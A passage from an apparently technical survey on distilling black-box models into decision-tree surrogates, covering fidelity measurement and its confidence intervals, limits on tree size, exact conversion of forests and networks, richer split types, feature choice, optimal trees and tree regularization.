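Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on simulated results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. Their paper is about testing language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no score. For 97 agreements out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%.

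If the tree and the model agree on all $n$ test inputs, we can be 95% confident that their true disagreement rate $d$ is at most about $3/n$. The chance of seeing no disagreements is $(1-d)^n$, which falls below 5% once $d$ is more than about $3/n$. For example, 300 matching outputs give 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most 1% of inputs. TREPAN's purity test, which 59 matching outputs would satisfy, uses the same calculation, since 3/59 is about 5%. Ruling out a disagreement rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 matching outputs.

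Measuring agreement on a rare class takes far more inputs than measuring overall agreement. Tree B's 80% agreement on flagged transactions comes from only 50 flags, so its Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%. Reducing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 250 flags, and about 5,000 random transactions to find them. Because the black box supplies the labels, the builder can run it on a large pool of unlabelled transactions, then test the tree on all the flagged ones and a sample of the rest. Weighting the two groups by their true shares gives the overall rate.

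These calculations assume the inputs are independent. If 1,000 transactions come from only 40 customers, and the tree tends to be right or wrong about all of a customer's transactions together, the real margin is much wider than the formula gives. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook interval also fails on small samples grouped this way, even with the standard correction for grouping.

When comparing two trees, it is better to look at the inputs on which they differ than to compare their separate intervals. Suppose one tree agrees with the model on 970 of 1,000 inputs and another on 960. If we treat these results as two unrelated samples, the difference is 1 point with a margin of error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance. But if both trees saw the same inputs, and only the first matched the model on 12 of them and only the second on 2, the margin is only 0.7 points.

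### Fidelity depends on the inputs

More test inputs reduce the sampling error, but they don't help if they are the wrong kind of input. Burger makes the choice of inputs part of the definition of fidelity. For a model $f$ that outputs a probability, a surrogate $T$ and a distribution of inputs $\mu$, the disagreement is

$$D_\mu(T, f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[\left(T(X) - f(X)\right)^2\right].$$

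Lower disagreement means higher fidelity. If the outputs are yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, $D_\mu$ is the disagreement rate. The evaluation distribution $\mu$ can differ from the distribution of the inputs used to grow the tree, and the same tree's fidelity can vary with the choice of $\mu$.

If one divides the inputs into separate regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$, the overall disagreement is a weighted average of the regional ones:

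$$D_\mu(T, f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\, D_{\mu(\cdot \mid A_k)}(T, f).$$

This explains why Burger's local surrogates could look twice as good overall as they were near the points they were meant to explain. Only 4.3% of the test inputs fell close to those points, while 78.3% fell in the outermost region, where disagreement was lowest, at 0.0437. The overall figure was correct for the whole neighbourhood, but it mostly reflected the outermost region.

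An average fidelity score can also hide a poor match for a particular group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found significant gaps in fidelity between subgroups for both local and global surrogates. The gaps were generally largest on a law-school dataset that records five racial groups. They stayed about the same size after oversampling the rarer label, so class imbalance was probably not the main cause.

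A test set can also contain inputs that could never occur. In a second experiment, Burger generated new inputs by adding Gaussian noise to five numerical features from real US census records. About 73% of the results broke a physical rule, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or a negative capital loss. When both values are zero in the original record, independent noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference, but resampling real records produced no violations. Nearly three quarters of a fidelity score measured on the noisy inputs would come from impossible records.

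Burger's third experiment showed that fidelity can stay the same while the explanation changes. He used linear surrogates to explain a random forest's outputs for 250 people, sampling the neighbourhood in several ways. When he shuffled feature values between neighbouring records, the surrogates' disagreement with the forest on real test inputs stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of the explanations. Even drawing a second sample in the same way changed it in 8%. These surrogates were not trees, but a tree's root test could also change without affecting its fidelity.

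### Better than what?

A disagreement of 0.05 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Burger borrows a solution from forecasting, where a skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference. His target-model skill is

$$\text{TMS}_\mu(T; r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(T, f)}{D_\mu(r, f)},$$

where $r$ is a reference predictor tested on the same inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the reference always outputs the model's average on the test inputs, the formula is the same as R².

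In his first experiment, the surrogates removed about three quarters of the constant reference's disagreement with the model over the whole neighbourhood (average skill 0.742), but only about a quarter near the target points (0.258), where agreement mattered most.

A reference would have been useful in the credit-card example, where a tree that always outputs "no default" agrees with the network on about 75% of clients. Relative to that tree, the I-Net's 75.8% fidelity gives a skill of less than 0.05, and the tree with 25.3% fidelity has a skill of about −2. But adding a reference doesn't fix a poor measure. In the fraud example, tree B finds 80% of the flags, yet its skill relative to tree A is −0.1 because it disagrees with the model slightly more often.

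A constant is the least demanding reference, and a tree of the same size grown from the true labels is much harder to beat. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) included such a tree in its comparison of 12 ways of explaining random forests. Across the paper's three simulated classification tasks, this tree and one grown from the forest's outputs tied for the best average rank in agreement with the forest. On one task, recognising digits from a faulty display with irrelevant features added, the tree grown from the true labels matched the forest better than any of the six methods that the researchers could run on classification tasks, even though it was grown without using the forest's outputs.

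The likely reason is that both models had learned the same strong patterns from the same data. Some of a surrogate's fidelity may therefore come from those patterns rather than from anything specific to the black box. The part specific to the black box is the amount by which the surrogate's fidelity exceeds that of the tree grown from true labels. This difference is not always zero. On 39 real classification datasets, the three methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues ranked highest for agreement with the forest included two kinds of tree grown from the forest's outputs, but not the tree grown from true labels.

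### Explaining the data or explaining the model

Many people read a surrogate to learn about the world: a hospital might want to know what drives costs, for example, and the network that predicts them is only a means to that end. Eshbaugh tested whether high fidelity justifies this, using linear surrogates. The linearity score $\lambda(f)$ of a network $f$ is the R² between its outputs and those of the linear model $g$ that best imitates it:

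$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A score near 1 means a linear model can reproduce the network's outputs almost exactly. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network, fitted a linear surrogate to it, and trained another linear model directly on the data. The last three columns below give each model's R² against the true values.

| Dataset | Linearity score | Network | Linear surrogate | Linear model trained on the data |
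|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve, $x \sin x$ plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The synthetic curve checked that the score is low when it should be. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted actual costs worse than a linear model built independently of the network. The network's advantage over the linear model lay in the 8% of variation that the surrogate didn't reproduce.

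The gap is oddly large, though. If both linear models are least-squares fits over the same inputs, they can differ only if the network's errors follow a linear trend (for instance, if it underestimated costs by a little more for each extra year of age). A gap of 0.11 in R² would mean that this trend accounts for most of the 0.13 that the network fails to predict. A network with such a simple flaw would be easy to improve, so the size of the gap may be partly due to how the models were fitted. The result shows that a high-fidelity surrogate can predict less accurately than a directly trained model, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens or how large the difference tends to be.

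The third dataset was California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of areas by income and also tested it on the poorest 10% and the richest 10%. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the richest areas, yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle areas and better in the richest ones. The surrogate's fidelity to the network hardly changed, but the network itself was much less accurate in the richest areas.

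In the poorest areas, R² fell to 0.289. Eshbaugh attributes this to highly nonlinear behaviour there. R² could also have fallen because the network's outputs vary less among poor areas, which lowers it even if the typical error stays the same.

For someone who wants to understand insurance costs, it makes sense to fit a readable model directly to the data and use a surrogate only if the surrogate predicts costs better. An auditor still needs the surrogate, because a linear model of true costs would not show the network's mistakes.

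### A testing procedure

1. Before growing the tree, set aside some real inputs, label them with the black box, and use them only for the final test. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) measures fidelity on both training and test data, and a large gap between the two suggests that the tree has memorised individual examples. A builder who tries several tree sizes should choose between them on a separate set. With only a few hundred records, one split may be lucky, which is a good reason to copy Bastani and colleagues, who reported medians over 20 random splits.

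2. Calculate the same measures for a constant output and, if true labels are available, for a tree of the same size grown from them. If the surrogate barely beats the constant, its tests say little about the model. Even a surrogate that beats both may match the model for the wrong reasons.

3. Report agreement separately for each output, each leaf and any group of people who matter to the audit, together with the number of test inputs behind each figure. A leaf that only 12 test inputs reached has no reliable fidelity, even if all 12 matched.

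4. Test the tree on inputs from a different source, such as another hospital or a later year. This is cheap, because the black box provides the labels. *RECAST*, for example, includes a test with training data from California in 2018 and test data from Michigan in 2014. The result belongs in a separate row, since pooling it with the ordinary test inputs would produce an average over a population that doesn't exist. Remove impossible inputs from any made-up test set, unless the purpose is to see how the model handles them.

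5. Extract the tree at least ten times with fresh samples, and compare both the tests and the outputs. Requiring identical trees is usually too strict. Zhou and colleagues point out that if each of 31 splits has a 95% chance of staying the same, the most common tree will appear in only about 20 of 100 runs, because $0.95^{31}$ is about 0.2. It is more informative to see how far down from the root the trees agree, and how often they give the same output on the held-out inputs. If the outputs match but the tests differ, the model's behaviour has several equally good descriptions, and nobody should quote a test from one of them as the model's own rule.

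## How large the tree must be, and how richer tests shrink it

A surrogate tree that scores poorly on held-out inputs may be too small. Some models can't be copied well by any small tree, and querying them on more or different inputs won't help. The builder can allow a larger tree, or keep the tree small and use more complex tests at its nodes or more complex prediction rules at its leaves. Either choice can make the tree harder to read.

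### Functions that no small tree can copy

The standard example is the parity function, which takes $n$ yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". The earlier rule that approves applicants who have a guarantor or a house but not both is parity with $n = 2$.

Suppose a path in the tree tests only nine of the ten inputs before it reaches a leaf. Changing the tenth input always reverses the parity but leads to the same leaf, so the leaf is wrong on exactly half of the input combinations that reach it. An exact copy therefore has to test all $n$ inputs on every path, which takes $2^n$ leaves, or 1,024 for ten inputs. A tree with 100 leaves can give at most 100 of the 1,024 combinations their own leaf, and it gets half of the others right. Its fidelity is therefore at most 55%, barely better than guessing.

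Trees grow large partly because their branches never rejoin. Vidal and Ferry describe decision diagrams, which allow branches to merge and can express parity and counting rules compactly. A diagram that computes the parity of ten inputs needs 19 internal nodes, because it tracks only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. But many paths lead to the same node, so a reader can no longer turn each leaf into a single if-then rule.

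Few real models compute parity over many inputs, but many of them weigh one quantity against another. Take the earlier model that approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, and suppose that income and debt both run from 0 to 1 and that applicants are spread evenly over the resulting square. A tree can cut the square into $m$ vertical strips by income and then test debt once in each strip. The best threshold is the height of the diagonal at the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong on two small triangles per strip, each with two sides of length $1/(2m)$, so its total error is

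$$m \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2m}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

The tree needs 25 strips to agree with the model on 99% of applicants. That takes 24 tests of income to separate the strips and one test of debt in each, or 49 tests in total. Agreeing on 99.9% takes 250 strips and 499 tests. A reader could go through all 49 tests of the smaller tree without noticing that the model just compares income with debt.

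A third feature can require a much larger tree. If the model approves anyone whose income exceeds the average of their debt and their rent, the tree can divide debt and rent into $m$ intervals each and test income once in each of the $m^2$ combinations. The error is $1/(6m)$, so 99% agreement takes 17 intervals each for debt and rent, which gives 289 combinations and 577 internal nodes.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves a general result of this kind for evenly spread inputs, a border that is a slanted line or plane, and thresholds that can only fall on a grid with $B$ equal intervals per feature. Under these assumptions, the disagreement is at least some constant divided by $B$, and with $d$ features the border crosses about $B^{d-1}$ grid cells. Garrido-Merchán treats this count as a lower bound on the number of rules, but one rule can cover many cells.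 If only income and debt affect the decision, 25 strips are enough however many other features the data contain. The bound is a better guide when the border depends on all the features.

### Turning a forest into one tree

Converting the black box into a tree exactly might avoid the problem. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) introduced an algorithm that turns a random forest into the smallest tree with identical outputs. The name comes from the 1996 born-again method, which produces only an approximate copy.

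A forest compares each feature only with the thresholds that appear in its trees. Those thresholds divide the input space into cells, and the forest's output is constant within each cell. The algorithm works on regions, which are boxes of neighbouring cells. If every cell in a region has the same output, the region needs only a leaf. Otherwise the algorithm considers every way of splitting the region in two. The depth $\Phi(R)$ of the shallowest exact tree for a region $R$ is

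$$\Phi(R) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits}} \max\{\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\ \Phi(R_{\text{right}})\}.$$

The algorithm stores the answer for each region, so it solves each one only once. Even so, five features with nine thresholds each produce 100,000 cells and about 500 million regions. The algorithm skips most of these regions by using simple bounds. For example, a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it.

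Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves, so no known algorithm is fast on every forest. Even checking that a given tree matches a given forest everywhere is NP-hard. They also prove that the shallowest exact tree is no deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. A tree within that bound can be built by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and labeling each final leaf with the trees' vote. For ten trees that are each three tests deep, this gives a depth of 30 and up to $8^{10}$ leaves, or about a billion.

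The trees in their experiments were far smaller than that. They built ten forests of this size on each of six datasets, then found the smallest exact tree for each forest. The table shows the average number of leaves for each dataset.

| Dataset | Whole forest | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 35.9 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
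| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 13.2 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 169.7 | 79.0 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 21.5 |

On three datasets the exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest, and on the other three it had several times as many. The breast-cancer tree has about 890 leaves, but the dataset has only 683 patients, so at least 200 leaves contain no patient. These empty leaves exist because the forest gives an output for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man, and an exact copy has to reproduce all of them.

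The last column shows the results after Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training example on one side. They pruned the shallowest exact trees, not the ones with the fewest leaves, so the pruned pulsar tree could be larger than the exact tree with the fewest leaves. The pruned trees average 33 leaves but are no longer exact. On breast cancer, the pruned tree was right on 94.6% of test cases and the forest on 95.3%, so they must have disagreed on at least 0.7% of cases.

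Vidal and colleagues call the pruned trees simple and interpretable, but their experiments measured size, speed and accuracy, not whether people could use the trees. The forests were also tiny compared with those in everyday use, which often have hundreds of deeper trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) points out that the exact algorithm's running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version by Vidal and colleagues still guarantees identical outputs but not the smallest size. It averaged 0.28 seconds instead of 234 and produced about 20% more leaves. It could also handle a dataset with 50 features in under a minute.

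### Turning a network into one tree

We can also convert many neural networks exactly into trees. The usual building block is the ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula.

This gives a tree directly. Each level tests whether one hidden neuron is on, meaning whether a weighted sum of the original inputs is positive. The weights differ between branches because they depend on which earlier neurons were on. Each leaf holds the linear formula for its combination of on and off neurons. With $h$ hidden neurons, the full tree has $2^h$ leaves, which is 4,096 for 12 neurons and about $8 \times 10^{28}$ for 96.

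Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, make the conversion practical by building only the branches that the available data reach, so the tree never has more leaves than there are data points. They tested their algorithm, RENTT, on three small classification datasets and extrapolated the trends to a network with 10,000 hidden neurons. Converting that network would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need between 31 and 630 GB of memory. An earlier algorithm that does not skip unused branches would take about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years.

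The outputs of RENTT's tree equal the network's on the data used to build the tree. A new input may need a branch that RENTT never built, and adding that branch requires the original network. Like the I-Net, RENTT needs access to the network's weights.

Monke and colleagues describe the resulting trees as "too complex to understand". Every test may involve every feature, and every leaf contains a formula. They use the trees to calculate how much each feature contributes to an output, not as explanations for people to read. The conversion also showed that some of their networks behaved as one linear formula on all the data, which suggests that these networks were more complicated than the task required.

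### Counting tests

If the builder accepts an approximate copy, richer tests can make it much smaller. The m-of-n test, which TREPAN uses, can replace a group of ordinary nodes when the model's decision depends on how many conditions are met. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with at least two of three advantages: a steady job, a home of their own and no missed payments. An ordinary tree tests for the job first, then for the home on both branches, and then for missed payments wherever the applicant has exactly one of the first two advantages. That tree has five internal nodes and six leaves, and a single 2-of-3 test gives the same decisions.

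An ordinary tree needs $\binom{n+1}{m}$ leaves to express an m-of-n rule over independent yes-or-no conditions, so the saving from richer tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. For example, the standard diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms. An ordinary tree would need 252 leaves for the five-of-nine count alone.

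Doctors use rules like this every day, so counting is not too hard for trained readers. But passing a counting test is a less specific reason, because two patients can each have five of the nine symptoms and share only one. So "the applicant passed the test" is a poor explanation without a list of the conditions the applicant met. A counting test is also easiest to follow when its conditions are related, as the symptoms of one illness are, and an algorithm that picks conditions to improve its score won't necessarily pick related ones.

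### Weighted sums

An m-of-n test is a weighted sum in which every condition has weight 1, while an oblique split allows any weights. In the lending example, the single test "income minus debt is above zero" replaces all 49 internal nodes and copies the model perfectly.

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, note that oblique splits reduce a tree's depth but are harder for people to read than simple comparisons. A split on two features measured in the same currency is easy to understand, but one such as "0.6 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × years employed − 0.4 × age > 0.1" is hard to interpret because the weights depend on the units and a low value of one feature can cancel out a high value of another. The formula alone doesn't show which feature decided a particular case.

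Good oblique splits are also harder to find. With 1,000 inputs and ten numerical features, there are at most 9,990 axis-aligned splits, and a computer can try them all. Oblique splits can divide the same inputs in more than $10^{23}$ ways, so the algorithm can try only some of them.

A sensible compromise is to allow each split only two or three features, with small whole-number weights. Vidal and Ferry describe SLIM, an optimisation method that finds scoring systems of this kind, similar to those hospitals use to estimate a patient's risk of dying. SLIM produces one score for the whole task, but a tree builder could apply the same limits to each split.

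### Formulas in the leaves

A tree whose leaves each output a constant needs many leaves to approximate a black box whose numerical output changes smoothly. If the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, the tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.01 of it everywhere. A single leaf containing a linear formula would match it exactly.

Linear model U-trees, which Liu and others used in 2018 to copy game-playing networks, put a linear model in every leaf. The reader has fewer rules to follow, but each is harder to understand. A feature's weight can be positive in one leaf and negative in another, so "higher income raises the score" may be true only for part of the population. Weights are also unreliable when features are strongly correlated. If income and savings nearly always rise together among the inputs in a leaf, the linear model can put most of the weight on either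 one with almost no effect on fidelity.

Deproost and colleagues divide the input space by distance instead of using a tree. Each region has a reference point and a linear formula, and an input uses the formula of its nearest reference point. To copy a trained agent, their method starts with one region and fits its formula. It then looks for situations in which the formula's action has a low value by the agent's own estimates, groups similar ones, and makes the centre of each group a new reference point. This adds regions where the formula chooses poor actions, rather than wherever its outputs differ from the agent's.

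To find out which formula applies, a reader has to compare the input's distances to all the reference points. This is easy to picture on a map with two features, but with eight features in different units, it is harder to follow than a short path of yes-or-no tests.

Another way to divide the work is to use a mixture of trees. *MoËT* (Vasić et al., 2019) uses a gating function based on weighted sums to distribute inputs among several small trees. One version blends the outputs of all the trees. The other picks a single tree for each input, so the reader needs to follow only the gate and that tree. The second version is a better explanation, because a blend of many trees is not much easier to read than a random forest, which is itself a model that people build surrogates to explain.

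### Soft trees and neural-backed trees

The trees so far send each input down one path. In the soft trees that Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2017, in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, each internal node sends an input right with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each input feature, and $b$ is a learned constant. Each leaf holds a probability for every class. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, the whole tree can learn by gradient descent, like a neural network, instead of one split at a time.

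Frosst and Hinton tested this on recognising handwritten digits. A convolutional network classified 99.2% of test images correctly. A soft tree eight tests deep reached 94.5% when trained on the true labels and 96.8% when trained on the network's outputs, which closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. These figures measure accuracy against the true labels, not how often the tree agrees with the network (its fidelity).

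The tree has 255 internal nodes with 784 weights each, one per pixel, for a total of about 200,000 weights. Since the inputs are images, a person can at least view each node's weights as a picture and see roughly which strokes it responds to. That would not work for a table of applicants' details.

A soft tree's decision can also draw on all the paths at once, as Deproost and colleagues note, rather than following just one. If an input has a 90% chance of taking the more likely branch at each of eight nodes, the most likely path has a probability of only 43%. Using only the most likely leaf's output restores a single path, but that path still consists of eight weighted sums over every pixel.

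Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan and others introduced in 2020, keep most of the network. An image network usually ends in a layer with one list of weights per class. The method groups classes with similar weights into a hierarchy, in which cats and dogs might share a branch, and gives each node the average of the weights below it. At each node, the input goes to the branch whose weights best match the features the network computed. The network is then trained further to improve these decisions.

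On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the tree and the original network each scored about 97.6% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the tree scored 83.0% and the network 82.1%. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the tree scored 76.6% and the network 77.2%. Ordinary trees that use raw pixels score far lower.

But the tree explains only the model's last step. It can show that the model classified an image as "animal" rather than "vehicle", and then as "dog" rather than "cat". The features behind those decisions still come from millions of weights that nobody has interpreted. The group names are also guesses, because the method forms each group from similar weights before it is labelled. A group labelled "animal" might be based on the images' backgrounds.

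### Better features

The choice of features can matter as much as the kind of test. In the lending example, an oblique split could replace 49 nodes, but an ordinary split could too if the builder first added a feature called "income minus debt". The tree would give the same outputs, and its one test would have a name that a loan officer already understands.

Builders can choose features by hand or let an algorithm pick them from a long list of candidates. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020), Bewley, Lawry and Richards used decision trees to imitate agents in a traffic simulation, and an algorithm selected the features from many combinations of the simulator's basic variables. The trees and their features together formed a hypothesis about what the agents respond to.

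Garrido-Merchán's study measures how much features can matter by using the same tree-growing methods with two sets of features. The task is a grid game in which an agent must fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. A neural network, the teacher, learned the game on an 8 × 8 grid. Garrido-Merchán then copied it with CART and VIPER, the latter a method designed for copying agents.

One set of features gave the coordinates of the agent and the objects. The other described relations, such as whether the agent is facing the door and which move leads along the shortest path to the key. A third kind of copy used the same relations in a list of rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language. The table shows the average score over 15 teachers on the original grid and on two other grid sizes that none of the copies were trained on.

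| Player | Median size | 8 × 8 grid | 6 × 6 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 12,038 weights | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| CART, relations | 17 leaves | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relations | 14 leaves | 0.969 | 0.947 | 0.979 |
| Prolog rules, relations | 9 rules | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |

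The trees that used relations were more than 20 times smaller and played as well as the teacher. The trees that used coordinates failed completely on the new grids, because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" means something different when the grid changes size. Garrido-Merchán writes that the coordinate trees matched the teacher on the original grid, but they scored 0.612 and 0.505 there, well short of the teacher's 0.966.

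The comparison also shows that the logic program did not make the difference, because ordinary trees did at least as well with the same features. The trees agreed with the teacher on about 98.7% of held-out states, compared with 90.7% for the Prolog rules.

The small trees are small partly because some of the computation happens in the features. Computing the feature "which move leads along the shortest path to the key" requires a search through the whole grid. With that feature available, the tree only has to decide whether to head for the key, the door or the goal. In a similar game in the same study, the complete Prolog program had 133 lines, most of which computed the features for the handful of rules at the end. A person who reads only the rules has to trust that the features do what their names suggest.

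"Go to the key, then the door, then the goal" describes the strategy better than a 359-leaf tree of coordinate tests. But the teacher network may not search for shortest paths. The tree's builder supplied that idea, and the tree's agreement with the teacher shows only that the idea predicts the teacher's moves.

Some tasks have no obvious relations to use. Garrido-Merchán also copied agents that control simple physical systems, where the inputs are quantities such as positions and speeds. With finer thresholds, the rule list for balancing a pole on a cart grew from 9 rules to about 120. The list for landing a spacecraft, which has eight input features, grew from 20 rules to about 300. Even then, it agreed with the teacher on only about 78% of states.

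### Searching for the best tree

A builder can also improve fidelity without a larger tree or richer tests by replacing greedy splitting with an optimal tree algorithm. Such an algorithm searches for the tree of a given size that makes the fewest mistakes on a fixed set of examples.

Trying every tree is impractical. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are $100^7$, or $10^{14}$, ways to fill the seven internal nodes of a tree three tests deep. Vidal and Ferry describe two main ways to avoid trying them all. One writes the problem as a set of equations and constraints and passes it to a general-purpose solver. The other breaks the problem into smaller ones and saves the answers. For example, testing income and then age leaves the same group of people as testing age and then income, so the algorithm solves the rest of the tree for that group only once. It also abandons a partial tree once it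 can prove that no completion will beat the best tree found so far.

Several studies that Vidal and Ferry cite found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. Those studies used true labels, so the gain in fidelity to a black box could differ. That gain should be largest for models that rely on combinations of features, as in the rule about a guarantor or a house.

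This kind of search suits surrogates well because queries to the black box can supply enough examples to keep an optimal tree from fitting chance patterns. According to Vidal and Ferry, the running time of methods that save partial answers depends mainly on the number of features and possible thresholds, so extra examples should add relatively little time. When there are too many features for a full search, SPLIT searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses greedily near the leaves, which comes close to the best tree in much less time.

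An optimal tree uses ordinary tests, so it is no harder to read than a greedy tree of the same size. But the word "optimal" can make it sound more definitive than it is. Vidal and Ferry stress that many different models often perform almost equally well, and some algorithms can list all the small trees within a chosen distance of the best. The earlier warning against quoting one tree's test as the model's own rule therefore applies to optimal trees too. Optimal search also cannot avoid the size limits, since any ordinary tree needs 1,024 leaves to represent ten-input parity.

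### Whether people can read the result

Most of this work judges readability by node count or the builder's own opinion. Garrido-Merchán says that interpretability is a stand-in for other goals, such as making a system easier to audit, and that the study did not measure it. Monke and colleagues suggest a user study as future work and note that many papers on explanation methods lack one.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans and others asked people to solve problems using decision tables, ordinary trees, ordinary rules and rules with weighted sums. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. This suggests that layout matters as well as size, since a table and a tree can contain the same rules.

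Bastani and colleagues also ran a user study. People found their extracted trees, which used only axis-aligned splits, at least as easy to interpret as the alternatives. Wan and others reported that neural-backed trees helped survey participants spot the model's mistakes. Their survey is evidence that people can follow a list of choices between named groups, but it doesn't show that the names describe what the network detects.

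Before choosing a richer tree, a builder can give people the tree and some held-out inputs, ask them to predict the black box's outputs, and compare their answers with the real ones. Suppose a small tree with oblique splits has 97% fidelity but people follow it correctly only 85% of the time, while a plain tree has 92% fidelity and people follow it correctly 98% of the time. If there are two possible outputs and the two kinds of error are independent, readers of the oblique tree will predict the black box correctly in about 83% of cases and readers of the plain tree in about 90%. The plain tree would then be the better explanation despite its lower fidelity.

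## Training the tree and the network together

Larger trees, richer tests and better features all leave the network unchanged. A developer who is still training the network can instead change it so that a small tree fits it. This is possible because a network can usually reach about the same accuracy with many different sets of weights. Some of those sets make the network behave much more like a small tree than others do, but ordinary training does not favour them.

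### Adding path length to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that lower a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong the predictions are. Tree regularization, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), adds a second term for the size of the tree needed to copy the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_n, f(x_n;\theta)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

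Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network $f$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error on example $n$, $\Omega(\theta)$ is the average path length of the surrogate tree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $\Omega$ for the current weights takes three steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and round its outputs to yes or no.
2. Grow an ordinary tree from those outputs, and prune any branch that doesn't improve its match on separate validation data.
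3. Send each training input down the tree, count the tests on its path, and average the counts.

If 90% of applicants reach a leaf after one test and the other 10% after six, the average path length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose this measure because it counts the steps a person would need to work out a typical output by hand. It also allows a long branch for a few unusual cases, which a count of nodes would penalise. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2021), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues later tried penalising the number of nodes instead. As they raised the penalty, the networks tended to jump from complicated and accurate to trivial, with little in between. But a short average path doesn't guarantee a small tree, so someone may be able to follow one case through the tree without understanding all of it.

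Path length has no useful gradient, which is a problem because gradients tell the training algorithm which way to move each weight. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree exactly as it was, and occasionally changes a test near the root and everything below it. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network, here called the estimator, to predict the path length from the weights. Its prediction $\hat\Omega$ changes smoothly, so it can stand in for $\Omega$ in the loss. The estimator's own weights $\xi$ minimise

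$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(\theta_j) - \hat\Omega(\theta_j;\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert\xi\rVert^2 ,$$

where the last term keeps $\xi$ small. Each training example for the estimator is a complete set of network weights, often thousands of numbers, paired with the true path length of the tree grown from that network. In the first paper $J$ was only 50 or 100. Wu and colleagues collect these examples as the main network trains, add some from random weights and fresh starts, and discard old ones, since early weights say little about the current network.

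### Results in medicine and speech

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward from earlier steps. Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization with two standard penalties, L1 and L2, which keep the weights small. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The table gives the range of path lengths in which they report an advantage for tree regularization.

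| Task | Data | Path length | Gain in AUC | Fidelity of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes of sepsis | 11,786 intensive-care patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| Low immune-cell count in HIV | 53,236 patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| Detecting sounds such as "b" and "g" | 630 speakers | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

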